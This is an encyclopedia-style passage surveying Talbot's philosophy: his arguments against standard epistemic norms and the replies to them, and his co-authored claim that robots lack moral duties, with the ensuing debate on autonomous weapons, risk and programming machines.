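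These everyday beliefs cannot be boring in the 2019 paper's sense, because if they had only infinitesimal value, no number of them would be worth even a small loss of certainty about the meaning of life. But if they have ordinary value, the two judgments are hard to reconcile. Suppose it is worth giving up one percent of one's certainty about the meaning of life to save 1,000 everyday beliefs. If each percent has the same value and the values add up, it is worth giving up all of it to save 100,000. A large enough number of small everyday losses would be as bad as losing those 100,000 beliefs, which contradicts the judgment that no number of small losses could be bad enough.

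A formal theory could assign more value to some percentage points than to others. But then at least one of the hundred points would have to matter more than any number of small everyday losses, and it is hard to say which one.

This is the aggregation problem applied to epistemology, and Talbot calls it the "epistemic headaches-for-lives challenge" after the version in ethics. It may be harder to solve than the ethical version, because opponents of aggregation in ethics can compare people's claims to help one at a time, while beliefs have no such claims and one person holds all of them.

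### *The End of Epistemology As We Know It*

In the book, published in 2024, Talbot widens the argument beyond consequentialism. He considers whether epistemic norms might matter because we should respect the truth, because beliefs guide action, or because of their role in social life. He argues that none of these explanations supports the norms philosophers usually defend.

His argument starts from the claim that most possible beliefs are pointless. It matters whether people have correct beliefs about the moral value of human beings, but it hardly ever matters whether they are right about the number of grains of sugar in a jar. If a norm such as "believe what your evidence supports" applies equally to both, there must be some explanation of why the norm matters in the cases where it does.

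Even when a belief matters, it often only has to be good enough. For example, a driver might believe that the next gas station is 50 miles away when it is 51. The belief is false but close enough for deciding whether to fill up. Talbot concludes that in such cases truth itself does not matter, and neither do evidence, reliability or knowledge, which philosophers value for their connection to truth.

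He also argues that "good enough" norms matter more than norms that require the greatest possible accuracy. Suppose following the strictest norm leads to beliefs worth 100, a "good enough" norm to beliefs worth 98 and a very lax norm to beliefs worth 40. Moving from the lax norm to the "good enough" one gains 58, but moving from there to the strictest gains only 2. On this view, people are sometimes permitted to hold a slightly worse belief for no reason.

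Talbot argues that even when truth is important, standard norms do not aim at it properly, because they forbid people to sacrifice one true belief for the sake of others. His most realistic example is that researchers who overestimate their abilities are more likely to make discoveries. If so, a belief that goes against the evidence may improve a person's beliefs overall. He already used this idea in the 2014 paper, but here he applies it against every proposed explanation of the standard norms. He argues that an explanation is wrong if it rules out all such trade-offs, and that if it allows some of them, it does not support norms that forbid them.

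Talbot expects his replacement norms to overlap significantly with the standard ones. Unlike the standard norms, they would sometimes permit beliefs that are incoherent, contrary to the evidence or clearly false.

### The defense of the standard norms

The traditional defense is that no belief is pointless. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford argued that even a trifling belief held without evidence makes a person more credulous, and that credulity spreads to others. It is also often hard to predict which beliefs will matter. This supports a general habit of following the evidence, but it does not show that every departure from it is a mistake.

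The most detailed response to the book is Baras's *Searching for Epistemic Norms that Matter*, a review for the journal *Analysis*. Baras's first reaction was that Talbot could not be right, because Bayesian norms, which use probability theory to set how confident people should be, plainly matter. Researchers rely on them to test medical treatments, and forecasters rely on them to predict the weather.

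Baras agrees that some beliefs are pointless but doubts that this counts against the standard norms. A pawn in chess may not move sideways. It doesn't matter how anyone moves a pawn when they are not playing, but that is no reason to change the rules. Similarly, norms that aim at accuracy can matter whenever accuracy matters, and it is no mystery why they don't matter the rest of the time.

Baras also rejects the argument that "good enough" norms matter more, because the argument compares each norm with a different alternative. In the example above, the "good enough" norm gains 58 points over the lax one, but the strictest norm gains 60. This objection seems to defeat the argument. Talbot could still make the more modest claim that the last two points are too small to require anyone to pursue them.

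On trade-offs, Baras cannot think of a realistic case in which people should convince themselves of an obvious falsehood. He suggests that overconfidence helps researchers only because they are irrationally reluctant to take on projects that will probably fail. A project with a 10 percent chance of a major discovery may be well worth trying, and a researcher who saw this clearly would not need to exaggerate the odds. Baras would rather people became more modest and more willing to take risks. He thinks they lose nothing by trying, because if they stay too optimistic, they will take the risks anyway.

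But they might manage to become modest without becoming bolder, and then they would make fewer discoveries. Baras cannot recall a good trade-off of his own, but this is unsurprising, because people who benefit from a false belief usually think it is true.

Baras also gives a reply that does not depend on how common trade-offs are. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics, although it is strictly false, because it is simple and accurate enough for most purposes. A norm that forbids all trade-offs might be useful in the same way, especially if people would choose trade-offs badly. Baras points out that Talbot says in the book that a norm can guide people who cannot obey it, like the debtor who cannot repay the full amount. If norms can be useful in these indirect ways, the standard ones may be good guides even if they are sometimes wrong about what to believe.

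This would save the standard norms as practical advice, but many of their defenders think a belief against the evidence is always a mistake, whether or not people would do well to follow a rule against it. Baras also suggests treating some theories as accounts of what the evidence supports, leaving open whether people should always believe what it supports. Talbot's arguments are about what we should believe, so they do not count against theories of that kind.

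Baras thanks Talbot for discussing the review and commenting on drafts, but Talbot does not appear to have published a reply. In a short notice, a reviewer for *Choice*, a magazine for academic libraries, called the book "a fresh take on epistemic norms" and hoped that Talbot would return to suggest norms that do matter. In the book's last chapter, Talbot only speculates about such norms. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, he is now working on how to bring epistemic norms into line with what really matters to us.

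## When robots should break moral rules

Talbot doubts that epistemic norms have authority over every belief. In "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing" (2017), he, Jenkins and Purves raise a similar doubt about whether the moral constraints on people also apply to robots. According to a review of *Robot Ethics 2.0* in The Philosophers' Magazine, they argue that robots are not really moral agents, so a robot ethics should be consequentialist, but that it does not follow that people may create robots that act this way. They add in the chapter's abstract that some kinds of uncertainty can make it permissible, and sometimes obligatory, to create robots that obey a moral view the builder thinks is false.

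Suppose a hospital robot could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting the visitor's organs. A surgeon who did this would violate the constraint against killing. If constraints do not apply to robots, the robot would not violate one by doing the same, and one death is a better outcome than five. But the constraint would still apply to the engineers who programmed it to do this, because they are people.

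### The earlier argument about killer robots

The claim that robots are not moral agents draws considerably on an earlier paper about autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) looked for objections to these weapons that would hold however much the technology improved.

One of their objections was that nobody can write out moral judgment as a complete set of rules. The philosopher John McDowell had argued that applying any moral code mechanically, however carefully written, would seem wrong in some cases. Since programmers give machines step-by-step instructions, Purves and his co-authors concluded that no machine could exercise moral judgment.

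They also objected that a machine would not act for the right reasons even if it always chose the right targets. They imagined a racist who joins the army to kill members of an ethnic group he hates. His country happens to be fighting a just war against them, and he obeys the rules of war, but something still seems wrong with sending him. A machine feels no hatred, but it would not kill for moral reasons either, and they compared it to a sociopathic soldier who cannot appreciate such reasons.

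Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots*, tests this by comparing a human soldier and a machine. The soldier has sound moral judgment but selects the wrong target 20 percent of the time, while the machine has no moral judgment and does so 5 percent of the time. It is hard to prefer the soldier just because he has better reasons. Purves and colleagues concede that an advantage like this could outweigh their objection. They think there is a serious reason not to use autonomous weapons, but they do not argue for an absolute ban.

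In 2017, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argued that machines have no moral duties to violate because they cannot act for moral reasons. A 2015 argument against letting machines kill had used much the same premise. The two conclusions are compatible, because sending a robot to war could be terrible even if the robot does nothing wrong when it kills.

Consciousness also became more important to the argument. In 2015 it was one of several things that moral judgment might require. In 2017, according to Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), Talbot and his co-authors claimed that robots cannot make moral decisions or act for reasons because they are not conscious.

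### What a machine without duties should do

If robots have no duties, they have no duty to produce the best outcome, so it is unclear in what sense they "should" act as consequentialists. Purves and colleagues had acknowledged a similar problem, that asking what a driverless car should do might seem as confused as asking what an avalanche should do. They suggested asking instead which movement of the car would have the morally better outcome, or what its programmers should have designed it to do.

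We can judge outcomes as better or worse even when what causes them has no duties. For example, it is better for an avalanche to miss a village than to bury it. On this reading, a robot should act as a consequentialist in the sense that only the results make its behavior better or worse. A deontologist can agree, because deontology is a view about what moral agents may do.

Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, agree that today's machines are not moral agents but think talk of what machines ought to do is misleading. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a toaster ought to toast bread, in the sense that it is defective if it doesn't. In that sense, an autonomous weapon ought to fire whenever it receives a properly authorized order, even if the target is an innocent civilian. This is neither what a person ought to do nor what would have the best outcome.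 Francis and Karhu therefore focus on what people may program machines to do.

This is also the question that matters in practice. The engineers behind the hospital robot could not excuse themselves by saying that the robot has no duties. A bomb has no duties either, but people still may not plant one wherever it would do the most good. So even if Talbot and his co-authors are right about robots, a deontologist needs a separate argument to show that anyone may build a robot that ignores constraints.

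### A small chance of a forbidden trade

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves base one argument on the fact that builders do not know which situations a robot will face. According to Francis and Karhu, the three suggest that it may be wrong to kill one person to cure any number of headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01 percent chance of death on someone for a 0.01 percent chance of curing a billion headaches. If so, engineers might be allowed to program a robot to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, provided the chance of it ever facing that choice was only 0.01 percent.

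The argument also needs the premise that as a harm becomes less likely, the constraint against risking it weakens faster than the reason to provide the benefit. The low probability is not enough by itself, because it reduces the expected benefit and the expected harm in the same proportion. At a 0.01 percent chance, or 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit falls from a billion cures to 100,000, and the expected harm falls from one death to one ten-thousandth of a death.

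For example, let each cured headache have a weight of 1, and let the constraint against certainly killing someone have a weight of 10 billion. These figures are only an illustration, and so is the rule in the last column:

| Chance that the choice arises | Reason to cure the headaches | Constraint, if it weakens in proportion to the chance | Constraint, if it weakens with the square of the chance |
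|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1 million | 100 |

If the constraint against killing weakens in proportion to the chance of killing, it outweighs the headaches in both rows. If it weakens with the square of that chance, the certain killing is wrong but the small risk is permissible.

Francis and Karhu call this premise fairly controversial. They would find it surprising if reasons not to harm people responded to probability so differently from reasons to benefit them. Even someone who thinks that no number of headaches could justify a killing can reject the premise. Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach have developed a theory of risk for people with such views that satisfies independence, a standard principle of rational choice. Suppose that leaving the headaches alone is better than killing someone to stop them. Independence implies that a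 0.01 percent chance of leaving them alone is also better than a 0.01 percent chance of killing someone to stop them, if everything else stays the same.

Talbot and his co-authors apply their argument to driverless cars. They suggest that it might often be justified to ignore constraints when programming these cars, because the cars will very rarely face a conflict between respecting rights and doing the most good. Francis and Karhu reply that this may be true of one car but not of a whole fleet. If each car has a 0.01 percent chance of getting into a certain kind of collision, it has a 99.99 percent chance of avoiding it. For a company that sells 100,000 cars, the chance that none of them gets into such a collision is

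0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.000045, or about 0.0045 percent.

The company should expect about ten of these collisions and can be almost certain of at least one. For the whole fleet's chance to be only 0.01 percent, as in the headache example, each car's chance would have to be about one in a billion. Given this objection, the argument still holds for single machines and extremely rare situations, but not for most products.

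It would be odd, though, if the answer depended on who chose the settings. If 100,000 owners each programmed their own car, each would take only a 0.01 percent risk of a collision, and perhaps each could ignore constraints, even though about ten collisions would still happen. Talbot's work on duties to stay out of harmful groups suggests a way to resist this conclusion, since he thinks such duties can hold even when one person's participation makes no difference.

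### The Reduction to Acts Thesis

Francis and Karhu doubt the argument from small risks, but they also think that people may sometimes program a machine to do what would be wrong for a person. They reject the Reduction to Acts Thesis, the claim that people may program a machine to do something in a situation if and only if an impartial human may do it in that situation. If the thesis were true, engineers could settle how a car should behave in a crash by asking how an impartial person should steer it.

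Francis and Karhu argue that programming is more like acquiring a disposition than like acting. An engineer who programs a car to brake for pedestrians does not make it brake on a particular occasion, and the car may brake many times or never.

This matters partly because other people may know about a disposition and respond to it. Suppose the police replace their hostage negotiators with robots that immediately use lethal force, killing kidnappers and hostages alike. If would-be kidnappers know this, there may never be another kidnapping, so it may be permissible to program the robots this way. But if someone took hostages anyway, it would seem wrong for a human operator to order such an attack.

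Their other argument, which also covers machines whose programming is secret, concerns who will be harmed. Three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have a disease that will take one of three equally likely forms. Each form is harmless to a different patient and kills the other two. A drug would save the two who would have died but kill the one who would have lived. A medical robot must give the drug to all three patients or to none.

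Once a doctor knows which form the disease has taken, giving the drug means knowingly killing one healthy patient to save two others. Most people would think this wrong. But suppose engineers must program the robot beforehand, when nobody knows who the victim would be. The drug would then lower each patient's chance of dying from two-thirds to one-third. Programming the robot to give it seems permissible, since this is in every patient's interest.

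An opponent can answer that the engineers should already judge it wrong to give the drug, because they would judge it wrong if they knew all the facts, whichever form the disease takes. Francis and Karhu reply that this principle conflicts with common sense about the small traffic risks of supplying headache pills. People might stop a delivery if they knew exactly whom it would kill, but hardly anyone thinks that all deliveries should stop.

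They also imagine replacing the drug with three drugs, one for each patient. Giving Ali his own drug halves his risk of death and affects nobody else, so it is permissible, like a dangerous operation on a cancer patient who will probably die without it. The same is true of Bianca's and Annabelle's drugs. But giving all three drugs has the same effects as giving the original one. The argument is persuasive because it is hard to say which of the three drugs the doctor should withhold.

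It also avoids the problem with large fleets, because a way of programming cars that lowers everyone's risk of death does so whether a company sells ten cars or a million. But Francis and Karhu do not claim that every policy in everyone's interest beforehand is permissible. In some circumstances, a robot that killed healthy people for their organs could lower everyone's risk of death, and most people would find such killing abhorrent.

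Johann Frick has argued for a stricter test, which requires every stage of a procedure, including those a machine carries out, to be justifiable to each person at the time. He imagines an automatic process that selects ten of 100 paraplegic children by lottery, kills them in medical experiments and uses the results to cure the other 90. Frick thinks it would be wrong to start the process even if the gamble were in every child's interest before the lottery, because nobody could justify the killings to the ten children once they had been selected.

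Francis and Karhu reply that when the machine kills the children, no human is doing anything that anyone could justify or fail to justify. They compare a case in which a doctor presses a button that immediately kills ten children at random, then experiments on their bodies. None of the children objected. The doctor's act passes Frick's test, because nobody knows who the victims are until they are dead. But it seems just as wrong as the lottery, so the test does not explain what is wrong with the lottery.

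They have more trouble with cases in which someone could stop the machine. If the doctor learns that Ali is about to die and can switch the robot off, it seems that the doctor should do so, which would make programming the robot pointless. Francis and Karhu suggest limiting their claim to cases in which nobody can interfere. Alternatively, fair programming might work like a fair lottery, whose result people may let stand even if they would not otherwise have chosen it. The limited claim would not cover many real machines, since there are good reasons to let people switch off dangerous ones.

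### Whether machines could be moral agents

Like Talbot and his co-authors, Francis and Karhu assume in their reply to Frick that machines are not moral agents. If the medical robot were a moral agent, it would be acting when it gave the drug, and that act would need a justification.

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, Cogley objects that the 2015 paper relies on an outdated picture of AI research. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go, learned which moves were good through trial and error. A machine could similarly learn about morality from examples that people had scored as better or worse. Danaher had made the same objection in 2015.

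Cogley adds that a useful military robot would need "machine guilt". This is an internal state, not necessarily a feeling, that represents having done something wrong and makes the robot less likely to do it again. He argues that a robot that responded to blame this way would be morally responsible within the area it had trained for, such as telling soldiers from civilians.

This is a good objection to the claim that machines can only follow rules that someone has written out. Today's leading AI systems learn from data, and they can discuss moral questions on many subjects, not just the one area Cogley expected. But he aimed the objection at the 2015 paper, and it is weaker against the 2017 chapter, because a machine that learns may still not be conscious.

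In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan argue that machines can make moral judgments without consciousness. They use a four-level scale from the philosopher James Moor. The lowest level covers things that merely affect people, such as a kettle that can burn someone. The second covers machines with safe behavior built in, such as a cash machine that pays out the correct amount. The third covers machines that represent moral principles and apply them to new situations, and the highest covers full moral agents with consciousness, intentions and free will.

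Formosa and Ryan put a very simple driverless car on the third level. It counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves toward the smaller group, because it is programmed to treat maximizing happiness as right. Talbot and his co-authors could accept that the car makes moral judgments in this sense and still deny that it has duties, because it could not understand why anyone might object to the principle it applies.

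Semler challenges the importance of consciousness, arguing that a being could act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality without feeling anything. If it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right and therefore helps, it acts for a moral reason. She adds that people often understand the moral importance of experiences they have never had, such as being a refugee.

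Semler also imagines a being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. It harms someone, knows this was wrong, can explain why and offers compensation. She sees no reason to deny that it is responsible, and complains that Talbot, Jenkins and Purves do not explain why a being without consciousness could not be a moral agent. Carissa Véliz's explanation is that a being needs some experience of pleasure and pain to be a competent moral agent. The people in Semler's examples all have some such experience, so the examples do not refute Véliz. Semler admits her view is partly speculative, since nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness.

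Semler thinks genuine artificial moral agents are still a long way off. She accepts that some present AI systems use moral concepts accurately, but says this may not be enough to possess those concepts. So if she is right, Talbot and his co-authors may still be right that today's robots have no duties, but they would be wrong to think that a robot could never have duties without becoming conscious.

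This possibility creates a strange problem for their view, because constraints would apply to a robot that became a moral agent. A simple hospital robot should kill the visitor to save five patients, but one that understood why killing is wrong should not. Anyone who cared only about outcomes would then have a reason to keep robots from understanding morality.

Talbot's department lists no later work by him on machines, although its list is only a selection. His co-authors have continued to write about the subject. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins examine why it should matter morally whether a machine or a human soldier kills someone in war, and whether deontological worries about autonomous weapons also apply to remotely controlled weapons.
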